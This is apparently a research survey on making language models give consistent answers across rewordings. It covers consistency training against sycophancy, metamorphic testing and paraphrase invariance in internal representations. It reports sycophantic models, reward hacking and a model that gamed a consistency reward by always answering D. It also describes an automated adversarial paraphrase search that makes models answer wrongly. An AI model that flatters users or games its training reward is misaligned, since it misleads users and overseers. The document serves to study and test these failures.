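| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
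| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

In every row, the correct cue lost about as much influence as the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues had written down in advance a prediction that all methods would make correct cues less effective, and it held in every training run. They planned the comparison on identical questions only later, so it deserves a little more caution.

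The objective explains this result. In BCT, the model's target is its answer to x, which it gave before anyone added a cue. Over many examples, the loss is therefore lowest when

p(answer | x, cue) = p₀(answer | x).

The cue doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it has no influence when the loss is at its minimum, whether or not the cue is correct. ACT applies the same requirement to activations, AttCT to attention weights, and RMCT to answer rates.

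A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose a model without a cue gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should rise to

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

BCT trains the model to keep it at 0.4. Some of the training in the experiment was harmful in this way. On 144 of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's answer without the suggestion was different, so BCT taught it to reject the right answer. The same happened on 114 questions for Llama.

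Gupta and colleagues tried to repair this by changing BCT's targets, but neither of their two versions made the models selective. By their standard, correct cues may lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. In one version, they sampled the targets from probabilities adjusted by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation. In the other, they used the answer key. They kept the model's clean answer if it was right, replaced a wrong one if the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. On Gemma, correct and wrong cues both lost less influence than under ordinary BCT.

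One likely reason is that the original models could hardly tell correct suggestions from wrong ones on these questions. They followed correct cues 58% to 66% of the time and wrong ones 56% to 59%. To favour correct cues, a model must recognise the right answer when it is suggested, and targets alone may not teach a small model to do that. Training therefore weakened a general habit of following suggestions, including correct ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning with cues that are correct half the time and reward the right answer in both cases. Their models still perform well when the cue is right. But this method needs an answer key, and consistency training was appealing largely because it did not.

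### The position of the cue

Every cue in the training data came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it, and BCT made Llama follow it more often. Cues after the options also influenced the original models more, but this does not fully explain the difference, which remained among cues that had been about equally strong at the start. ACT on Llama removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. Rewording the cue made little difference as long as it stayed where it had been in training, so what these models learned to discount depended more on a suggestion's position than on its wording.

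When each training cue was placed at one of four positions, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama its effect on cues before the question dropped by half. On Gemma, computing the loss only on the answer, instead of on the prompt as well, made BCT depend much less on position, even when every training cue came before the question. Neither change made the models selective.

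RMCT on Llama depended least on the cue's position. It looks similarly robust on Gemma in the table, but this is because Gemma favoured the answer D after training, choosing it for 54% of questions without a cue. A model that prefers D will resist cues for A, B and C without learning anything about cues. Gupta and colleagues therefore left out questions whose correct answer was the model's preferred letter, and counted every wrong answer as a failure. RMCT's reduction then shrank to 18% for cues just after the options and 10% for cues at the end.

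The problem was worse at higher learning rates, where Gemma trained with RMCT gave the same letter for every answer. The reward doesn't penalize this, because a model that always answers D gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue. Measuring only agreement would miss this failure, but measuring accuracy on the clean questions would reveal it.

### The heads that carry the cue

In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a cue to the answer. Some of these heads, the readers, attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and others, the writers, carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. This circuit already exists before instruction tuning. The new study used seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama to examine whether training removes the mechanism behind sycophancy or only weakens it.

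To study the errors that cues still caused after training, the researchers ran the model on the cued prompt but replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs on the prompt without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. In the original models, it had corrected 82% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The cues that still cause errors after training therefore act mostly through the same heads as before.

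In a further test, they copied the attention weights from some layers of a trained model into the original one. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of two blocks of layers before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Gemma's reader heads attended about a fifth less to the cue on the questions these two methods had fixed, but their attention had hardly changed on those where the cue still worked. Training seems to reduce what reaches the circuit and leave the circuit in place. That would fit the weak results for other positions and cue types, because a cue that arrives in an unfamiliar way can still act through the circuit.

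Earlier studies had concluded that BCT works differently from the methods that act inside the model. Irpan and colleagues found that the distance between activations on clean and changed prompts grew during BCT, even though the model's answers became more alike. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shift the activations in similar directions, while BCT shifts them in a different one. These findings are compatible with the shared circuit, since several different changes to a network can weaken the same route.

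Consistency training might wear off more easily if it weakens a mechanism instead of removing it. To test whether it wears off, Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each trained model on ordinary, harmless instructions. All of them began to follow cues more often, but so did the original model after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting that general effect, they found no clear sign that consistency training wears off.

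The two models are small and old, and they had to answer with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that write out their reasoning first, so larger models that reason may weigh a suggestion better. But the argument from the training objective doesn't depend on model size, so correct cues will probably lose some influence in larger models trained with these methods too.

### Models that were sycophantic beforehand

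Using the model's own answer as the target assumes that the answer is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that behaves badly on clean prompts would learn to behave badly on changed ones too. Africa and Mani (2026) tested such cases in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, producing 108 misaligned models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

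The training suppressed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. But it made sycophantic models more sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues, who cite this result, say the increase was statistically significant for ACT.

Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to which behaviours stay stable when the prompt changes. If a model praises every poem a user shows it, however the user asks, its answer to the clean prompt is also praise. That answer becomes the training target, so training strengthens the habit. A model that exploits a flaw only under particular wordings behaves differently on related prompts, and training may settle on the honest behaviour, though it can also spread the bad one. They recommend treating sycophancy by other means before consistency training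 and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards. They induced the faults in their models artificially and often used language models as judges, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in a model that picked up sycophancy in ordinary training.

### The case for optimizing self-consistency

Pres and colleagues argue in their position paper that developers should explicitly train models to give consistent answers. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss sycophancy that only shows when answers are compared. A model's praise for a business plan may look reasonable on its own, even if the model condemns the same plan when the user dislikes it. They doubt that more data will solve the problem, because developers have already used most publicly available text and the failures persist. Developers can get further training signal from how answers relate to each other,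 often without knowing the correct answer.

They also recognise that consistency alone has trivial solutions. One of their proposals is to maximise

L(θ) + λ · C(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L rewards good answers in the usual way, C is the average consistency score and λ sets the balance between them. The model that always answered D shows why L is necessary: it would get the highest possible C and a poor L.

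The experiments support the diagnosis that detecting a user's influence on an answer requires comparing answers, and they show that training on such comparisons reduces this influence. They give less support to training without correct answers, because the comparison doesn't distinguish a correct suggestion from a wrong one, or a good clean answer from a flattering one. Adding L doesn't fully resolve this. When the user's suggestion is right and the model's clean answer is wrong, L rewards the model for changing its answer and C penalises it, so a larger λ favours keeping the wrong answer.

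The problem is the relation that Pres and colleagues use for sycophancy. If it excluded opinions that count as evidence, L and C would agree again, but a person would have to identify those opinions, and consistency training would lose some of its simplicity. Pres and colleagues themselves mention Africa and Mani's finding, and their framework can express a better relation. The argument for optimizing consistency is therefore strongest for changes that can't carry evidence, such as changes to a prompt's format, and weakest for opinions.

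### An approximate invariance to sampled changes

A developer can train on only a sample of changes, and the loss measures only how alike the model's answers are on that sample. Suppose the refusal rate differs by 0.02 on average between the two prompts of a pair. Then at most 20% of the pairs can differ by 0.10 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.02. The bound allows large differences on a minority of pairs, and it does not apply to changes that the developer never sampled. The two-weight layer, by contrast, respects a swap for every input because of the pattern of its weights.

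Training often carries over to new changes. Hejabi and colleagues trained models on 5 or 10 formats and found better agreement on formats held out of training. Models trained on one dataset also agreed more often in 64 of 80 tests on another. Gupta and colleagues found that new wordings of a cue lost their influence almost as much as familiar ones. But nobody could have predicted from the training objective that the effect would carry over to changes in wording but not in position, so a developer has to test changes that were not in the training data.

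Developers can use the same method to train a model to answer alike in different languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked in English, but Sydney when asked in Swahili. They train models to give the same answer in both languages.

For the migraine drug request, a developer could pair the original with the versions that should get the same decision, check that the model's own recommendation is sound, and use it as the training target. The versions that may change the decision, such as the one with the neurologist's opinion, need their own targets. Otherwise, the model may learn to ignore that information as well as the wording.

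## Testing a model with rewordings

A developer who has trained a model to ignore rewordings, or put a rewriter in front of it, still has to find out whether this worked. The direct way is to send the system different versions of the same request and compare its decisions. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks a relation between two outputs, so it works even when nobody knows the correct output for either input. For a specification like the one for the migraine drug, the test has six steps:

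1. Choose the transformations, including some that ought to change the decision.
2. Produce several versions of each request under each transformation.
3. Check that each version keeps the meaning, or changes it as intended, and discard the others.
4. Run the model several times on every version, including the original.
5. Extract the decision from each reply.
6. Report the invariance error for each transformation separately, next to the results for versions that ought to change the decision.

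### Producing and checking the versions

A rewording should change only the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If only one version limits the answer to one word, the model's decision may change because of the format rather than the wording.

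*Same Question, Different Answers* describes a careful way to produce rewordings of a question. GPT-4.1-mini writes several, and a program discards those that share 80% or more of their words with the original, because near-copies would make the test too easy. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether each remaining rewording asks for exactly the same information as the original, and a smaller model checks whether the two imply each other. When people judged about 1,250 of the pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets.

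Without such filters, the results can be much worse. For *Say It Another Way* (2025), people rated 4,452 machine-written paraphrases and found that quality varied even among the five candidates for a single input. If a model does the filtering, a yes/no question is safer than a scale, because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rewording the instructions changes graded verdicts much more than binary ones.

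### Separating the wording from chance

Suppose a model refuses request x in 95% of runs and its rewording x′ in 85%. If the tester runs each once, the decisions differ with probability

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185.

Another model refuses both versions in 90% of runs, so it is perfectly invariant. If each version is run once, the two decisions still differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This makes it hard to distinguish the two models from single runs.

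Repeated runs can, because they also show how often the model disagrees with itself on identical text. Let p and p′ be the refusal rates for the two wordings. The disagreement between wordings, minus the average disagreement between two runs of the same wording, is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] = (p − p′)².

For the first model this gives 0.185 − 0.175 = 0.01, the square of the true difference of 0.10. For the second it gives zero.

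*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly uses repeated samples to separate the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to one question. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third component, the variation caused by the wording of the prompt. It ran each version only once, so it describes its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

Repeated runs are still needed when random sampling is turned off. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small model gave unsafe replies in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding. Estimates were close to zero after a few runs and settled only after a moderate number. This is expected when failures are rare. If a model gives harmful replies in 5% of runs, there is an 86% chance that three runs will include none.

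### Comparing decisions instead of strings

The scoring method can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 on school science questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. When a program scored the model by the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model read the replies and compared them with the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

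Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. But in their own check with human annotators, 73% of the questions across six datasets had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 instructions, so the wording changed the verdict for more than a quarter. On a set of hard science questions, only 52% had the same verdict. Average accuracy can hide these changes, just as total refusal counts can. In an extreme case from *Same Question, Different Answers*, a small Qwen3 model had the same accuracy on the original questions as in a majority vote over paraphrases, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

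For an agent that acts in the world, the decision is what it has done by the end of the task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares end states, such as whether a meeting is booked, and ignores the steps the agent took and the wording of its reply.

### Seven transformations and a control

The study of reasoning agents by de Zarzà and colleagues shows both the uses and the pitfalls of this kind of test. They applied seven transformations that should preserve the solution of a science problem:

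- leaving the problem unchanged, as a baseline
- paraphrasing it
- putting the facts in another order
- adding explanations that the solution doesn't need
- cutting the text to its essentials
- presenting it as an academic exercise
- presenting it as a business task

An eighth, the control, adds a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. The table shows how often each model's similarity to the reference solution changed by less than 0.05, and the average size of the change.

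| Model | Stable | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |

The control lowered every model's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.088 for Qwen3-30B to 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b. The models also had different weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1, for example, lost 0.171 when the facts came in another order.

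The table in De Zarzà and colleagues' paper doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more fragile, although they draw that conclusion. The larger Qwen3 model was less stable than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss model was far more stable than the smaller gpt-oss model. *Same Question, Different Answers* compared six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models were more consistent.

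The researchers ran each version only once, with random sampling on, so some of the changes are due to chance. The percentages fit counts out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions), so they seem to mix the control with the transformations that should change nothing. The similarity score is a poor substitute for comparing the answers, since two solutions that differ only in the final number may score almost the same. Because the researchers scored the control against the original solution, it shows whether extra text distracts a model but not whether the model changes its answer when it should.

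### Rewordings that change the meaning

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. The original statements came from Lean's library of checked mathematics, and GPT-4o reworded them in eight ways. One was to replace the connective, for instance "if and only if" with "exactly when".

GPT-4o often changed a theorem's meaning when it reworded the connectives. One theorem states that a number which divides both m and n also divides m + n. GPT-4o's version said that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The answer key marked models wrong for correctly answering "false". Of the 15 connective versions that two annotators checked, seven (47%) had turned a one-way statement into a two-way one like this. Removing them cut the average failure rate on connective changes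 from 22.2% to about 11%.

Thomas and Thomas propose an automatic check for such faults. It flags a version if at least six of nine models answer the original correctly but fail on the version, on the assumption that so many models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) introduced MathCheck, a set of mathematical problems in several versions. Thomas and Thomas also applied their check to this set, using four models and a threshold of three, and it flagged 4 of 129 groups, or 3.1%. In one flagged group, the correct answer to the original is how far someone is outside the range of a throw (200 feet), but the reworded problem leads models to give the length of the throw (1,200 feet).

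The table gives the share of groups in which each model answered both versions correctly. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the four flagged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (123) | 98.4% (123) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (122) | 95.2% (119) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (121) | 96.8% (121) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (120) | 96.0% (120) |

GPT-4o drops from second place to fourth because it had given the expected answer in three of the flagged groups where the other models failed. The ranking was already fragile, since neighbouring models were only one group apart.

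The check misses a fault if the models give the expected answer anyway. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the groups, they found four more faulty ones that the check had not flagged. In one, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times.

The check can also flag a sound version because the models all make the same mistake on it. In another flagged group, "half an hour a day" became "30 minutes a day", and all four models failed to convert the minutes. Thomas and Thomas treat this as a fault in the rewording, but 30 minutes is half an hour, so the models may have been wrong. Discarding a sound but difficult version also denies credit to a model that solved it when the others failed. A person should therefore read the flagged versions and a random sample of the others.

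### Correcting for faulty pairs

If a tester knows roughly how many pairs are faulty, the result can be corrected. Let s be the share of all pairs on which the model's decision changes, r the share of pairs that are faulty, t the share of faulty pairs on which the decision changes, and v the share of valid pairs on which it changes. Then

s = r·t + (1 − r)·v, so v = (s − r·t)/(1 − r).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are faulty and the model changes its decision on all of them. If its overall inconsistency is 12%, it changes its decision on 120 pairs, and only 20 of those are valid. Its inconsistency on the 900 valid pairs is therefore 2.2%.

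The value of v depends heavily on t. If the model changed its decision on only half of the faulty pairs, v would be 7.8%, and if it changed its decision on none of them, v would be 13.3%. A tester who knows just r and s can conclude only that v is between 2.2% and 13.3%. To narrow this range, people have to identify faulty pairs in a sample and count how often the model changes its decision on them. The uncorrected figure can also make the worse model look better, because a model that misses real differences in meaning changes its decision on fewer faulty pairs than one that detects them.

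### Reporting the results

A model's average score depends on which kinds of rewording the test includes. In FormInv, Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of versions that reversed a comparison, such as changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", while GPT-4o failed on none. But GPT-4o failed more often when a term was replaced by its definition, at 10.0% compared with Sonnet's 6.0%. The mix of rewordings can therefore affect which model scores better overall. The groups were small, however, and Sonnet's failure rate on reversed comparisons was 8.3% on a larger set of theorems.

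A model is also less likely to get every version right when there are more of them. If it answers each version correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k versions right with probability pᵏ. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had accuracies of 96.4% and 86.0%, so with six versions we would expect them to get every version right for 80% and 40% of the theorems. The actual figures were 82% and 50%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from their difference in accuracy. Haiku's higher-than-expected result also suggests that its errors cluster on certain theorems.

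To reduce the influence of accuracy, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. At least one rewording made DeepSeek V3 give a wrong answer on 4.7% of these and Haiku on 41.9%. But a model that guesses will get some originals right by luck and then seem to lose that knowledge under rewording. The researchers therefore ran the test again with eight samples per version. On 35.4% of the theorems Haiku knew, some rewording made it fail in at least six of eight samples, so its failures were mostly not due to chance.

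A model that always answers "true" would be perfectly invariant on these theorems, so Thomas and Thomas gave each of 50 theorems a false version by making one subtle change, such as dropping a condition, and then reworded both. Always answering "true" would score 50% on this set. Sonnet scored 93.2% and Haiku 89.3%. In the migraine drug example, the version in which the drug works for 6% of patients also tests whether the model responds to relevant information. So does the version with the neurologist's opinion, which is useful because consistency training can make a model ignore correct cues.

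### What 300 rewordings without a failure can prove

Suppose a tester draws 300 rewordings at random from a generator, and the model makes the right decision on every one. If it failed on 1% of the generator's rewordings, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049.

A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n.

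The draws must be independent. If the 300 rewordings are ten versions each of 30 requests, and failures cluster on certain requests, the sample may give little more information than 30 independent tests, which would give a bound of 10%. A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million requests.

The four options of a multiple-choice question have only 24 orders, so a tester can run them all. Nobody can list all rewordings of a request, so the tester has to sample them, and any bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the sample came from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which estimates how often rare failures will occur once a model has many users, likewise depends on test queries that resemble future ones. The paper suggests drawing them from earlier use of the model or from small trials.

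Bounding the failure rate on random rewordings doesn't help against a person who is looking for a wording that fails. If one in 10,000 of the generator's rewordings gets a harmful answer, a test with 300 random draws will find no failure 97% of the time. The person can instead read each reply, keep the changes that seem to help and try again, and they need to succeed only once. They can also use slang or a style that the generator never produces. The bound doesn't cover failures on those wordings, however common they are.

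Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated such a search in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions, rewarding it when a judge accepted that the meaning was unchanged but another model answered wrongly. Among TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase caused an error on 6.20%, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 14.57%. The paraphraser had trained on different questions and against a much smaller model, so a tester may be able to train one without access to the target model. But this training also rewards paraphrases that change the meaning without the judge noticing. Yu and colleagues report that changes in meaning do not explain the failures, but a tester who uses this method should still have people check the paraphrases that cause errors.

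Searching for failures can take far fewer samples than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), it took 198 times fewer in simulated driving and 3,100 times fewer in simulated walking. However, a search that finds nothing gives no bound like 3/n, because its attempts are not a random sample. The tester can report only the search method, the number of attempts and that none found a failure, and a better method might still find one.

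## Looking for the invariance in internal representations

Tests can't cover every wording a language model will receive, so it would be useful to detect a learned invariance by inspecting the model's internals, as one can see the two-weight layer's symmetry in its weights.

If, after some layer, all the activations that later layers use were the same for a request x and its rewording x′, the model would compute identical next-token probabilities for both. But two wordings practically never produce identical activations, and often they don't have the same number of tokens. Researchers therefore measure the distance between the activations, usually at the last token only, and compare it with the distance produced by a change in meaning.

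### Paraphrases against changes of meaning

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, start from anchor sentences such as "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?" One paraphrase of this anchor begins with "What's the deal with", and one altered version asks about capacitors instead of batteries. If h(x) stands for the activations after a given layer, the two differences to compare are

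p = h(paraphrase) − h(anchor)

m = h(altered version) − h(anchor).

If the layer represented only the meaning, p would be zero and m would not.

The dataset has 64,093 sentences, made up of 1,400 anchor sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a different meaning. A small Mistral model wrote the paraphrases in eight styles, such as formal, passive and verbose, and changed the meaning in seven ways, such as by negating the sentence or changing a quantity. The researchers then fed all the sentences to seven open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

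They measured p and m along 256 directions in the space of activations, and divided the squared size of m by the average squared size of p for the same anchor. A ratio above 1 means that changing the meaning alters the activations more than paraphrasing does. Along random directions, the average ratio ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the models. Random directions capture about the same share of any difference, so these numbers approximate the ratio of squared distances. Their square roots show that an altered sentence was typically about 75% to 93% as far from the anchor as a paraphrase was.

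This is probably because a paraphrase often changes most of the words, while an altered version may change just one. On another set of 210 pairs, where both kinds of change were small, random directions gave ratios of 1.32 for Qwen and 1.54 for Mistral. The distance between activations therefore depends on how much the text is rewritten as well as on its meaning. The researchers checked only a sample of the main dataset by hand, so faulty paraphrases may also have lowered its ratios.

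The same weakness affects embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models compute to represent a whole text. "You can take both drugs together" and "You can't take both drugs together" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings can be close, like the vectors of "increase" and "decrease". A tester who accepts a rewording because its embedding is close to the original's may therefore accept a negation of the original. *LAG-XAI* (Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues, 2026), which models paraphrase in sentence embeddings, lists negations that barely change the wording among the cases its model handled worst.

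### Directions that respond mostly to meaning

Overall distance can also hide an invariance. Suppose a paraphrase changes two activations by (3, 0) and an altered meaning changes them by (1, 2). The squared distances are 9 and 5, so the paraphrase looks like the bigger change. But a later layer that uses only the second activation would be unaffected by the paraphrase and would respond to the altered meaning.

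To find such directions, Ahtesham and Zhong trained a set of 256, which they call atoms, with two goals. A combination of at most 32 atoms should reproduce each change of meaning m, and the paraphrase differences p should be small along all of them. On variants left out of training, the ratio rose to between 1.05 and 2.05, compared with between 0.58 and 1.02 when they trained for the first goal only. The table gives the ratio for some kinds of change in four of the models.

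| Change of meaning | LLaMA | Qwen | GLM | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different entity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Different attribute | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 3.80 | 3.57 | 4.82 | 1.69 |
| All seven kinds | 1.88 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| All seven kinds, random directions | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Negation stands out most clearly, so these models do represent it, even if comparing whole vectors would miss it. A check on rewordings could measure changes along such directions instead of overall similarity. It would still be unreliable for entities, because replacing one drug's name with another might produce a smaller change along these directions than a harmless rewording of the request.

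The atoms carried over fairly well to new material. The ratio was between 0.96 and 1.76 on anchors not used in training, and between 1.13 and 3.32 on paraphrase styles left out of training. The individual directions were less stable across training runs. In five runs from the same starting point, only 24% to 47% of the atoms closely matched an atom from another run.

The paraphrase differences did not disappear at any layer. In LLaMA, the ratio was 1.83 at layer 4 and 1.91 at layer 8, and it stayed above 1 up to the last layer. In Falcon, it rose from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12 and fell to 1.05 at layer 28. Gemma's ratio was 14.03 at layer 4, but Ahtesham and Zhong don't count this as a better result, because the paraphrase differences in the denominator were unusually small there.

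For each paraphrase, they also checked whether the most similar of the 1,400 anchors was its own. With the full activations, it was in only 29% to 44% of cases, although some of the errors may be matches to another anchor on the same topic, since each topic has about five. For passive paraphrases in Qwen, the share was 11%. Using only the components along the atoms raised the overall share slightly for Mistral and Qwen and lowered it for the other five models.

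Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for separate directions near each anchor instead of one shared set. They used nine models and 57,400 sentences, with 20 paraphrases and 20 altered versions per anchor. Half of these served to find the directions and the other half to test them. For each direction v, they compute

λ(v) = average of (v·m)² / average of (v·p)².

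The part of the activations spanned by the directions with the largest λ is called the invariant part, and the rest is called the nuisance part. In an example from Llama, the largest λ values tended to rise towards the later layers.

Ten paraphrases produce no change along most of the thousands of possible directions. The denominator would be zero for those directions, so the method adds a small constant to it. A direction can therefore get a very large λ simply because these ten paraphrases happened to produce no change along it. Ten altered versions also give at most ten independent directions with λ above zero, although the method keeps up to 32.

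About 98% of the squared distance between groups of sentences with different meanings lay in the invariant part. In the other study, 32 of the shared atoms could reproduce only about half of the squared length of a change in meaning. These are different measurements, but the gap suggests that much of a model's representation of a change in meaning is specific to the sentence. Directions found near one request may therefore be of little use for another.

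### Paraphrase as an affine map

If rewordings acted like the rotations of a molecule, each rewording g would have a matching map ρ(g) on the activations, with

h(g·x) = ρ(g)·h(x) for every text x.

Mazurets and colleagues try a simple version of this idea, in which one affine map describes all paraphrases. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed shift:

T(x) = Ax + t.

Here x is the embedding of a sentence, a list of 768 numbers from the model Sentence-BERT. The researchers fitted A and t to pairs of tweets that people had judged to be paraphrases. They present the map as inspired by Lie groups, whose members vary continuously, as rotations do.

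Mazurets and colleagues tested the map on new tweets by comparing T(x) with the embedding x′ of the second tweet. A true paraphrase scored higher than a non-paraphrase with probability 0.7713, compared with 0.5 by chance. Comparing x directly with x′, without the map, gave 0.8405. They regard the loss as a trade-off for a map that people can interpret, and calculate that the map retains about 80% of the original performance above chance. But the identity map, which leaves x unchanged, is also affine and retains 100%.

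The result is less surprising given that a sentence has many paraphrases. If a sentence has embedding x and two of its paraphrases have embeddings x′ and x″, T(x) has to equal both, which is possible only if x′ = x″. One map can therefore fit every pair exactly only if, in each meaning class with three or more texts, all the texts have the same embedding. The identity then fits those classes as well.

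The map does have an inverse, and combining it with another invertible affine map gives a third, as in a group. The matrix stretches or shrinks vectors by very little, with an average deviation of 0.00025 from a factor of 1. Any random rotation has these properties too, however. For paraphrase, the inverse would also have to lead from x′ back to x. Because A hardly changes lengths,

‖T⁻¹(x′) − x‖ ≈ ‖x′ − T(x)‖,

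so the way back misses its target by about as much as the way out. If we apply T twice to get from a sentence to a paraphrase of its paraphrase, the two errors can add up.

These errors are large. Mazurets and colleagues give three examples from TURL, another collection of tweets. We can calculate the distance between two embeddings of length 1 from the angle between them, as 2·sin(angle/2), and compare it with the error after applying the map:

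| Pair of tweets | Distance without the map | Error with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Shifted emphasis | 0.77 | 1.27 |

In all three cases, the map moves the first embedding further from the second. Three examples are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the identity's better score on the first collection.

The researchers also take the map's lack of stretching as evidence that paraphrase preserves the amount of information in a sentence. But their fitting procedure penalises stretching, and the average deviation fell from 0.01005 to 0.00025 as they raised the weight of the penalty from 100 to 5,000. So the lack of stretching is at least partly due to the penalty.

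They also report that the map turns vectors by a stable angle of 27.84° and includes a reflection, which they link to changes such as active to passive. These two findings are incompatible under their own formula,

cos θ = (trace − 766)/2,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix after removing any stretching. For a matrix of this size that includes a reflection, the trace can't exceed 768 − 2 = 766. The cosine is then zero or negative, and the angle must be at least 90°.

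The evidence that the map holds beyond its corpus is weak. It separated paraphrases from other pairs with a score of 0.95 on the tweets used for fitting and 0.77 on new topics. If paraphrase acted in the same way everywhere, a map fitted to one topic should work for others, but separate maps for 15 topics scored 0.98 on their own topics and 0.59 on new ones. The results for TURL are examples, with no score. The reported average angles between paraphrases in the two collections (35.03° and 44.16°) don't depend on the map, because they are measured between the original embeddings.

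In a last test, Mazurets and colleagues applied the map to 1,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a language model. They flagged a false answer if its embedding was more than 1.108 away from where the map placed the correct answer. Only 10% of the true paraphrases in the tweet collection exceeded this limit, while 95.3% of the false answers did. But in the five most extreme examples, the correct answer is a word or short phrase such as "yes", and the false answer is a full sentence. A true answer in a full sentence might exceed the limit too. The test doesn't rule this out, because the false-alarm rate of 10% was carried over from the tweets.

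### Groups that exist inside a network

Language models have exact symmetries, but these change the numbers inside the network rather than the text. In an attention head, how much one token attends to another depends on the dot product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) have the dot product 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. If we change the model's weights so that the first number of every query doubles and the first number of every key halves, these vectors become (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), and their dot product is still 10. Every other dot product of a query and a key also stays the same, so the model gives the same output for every text.

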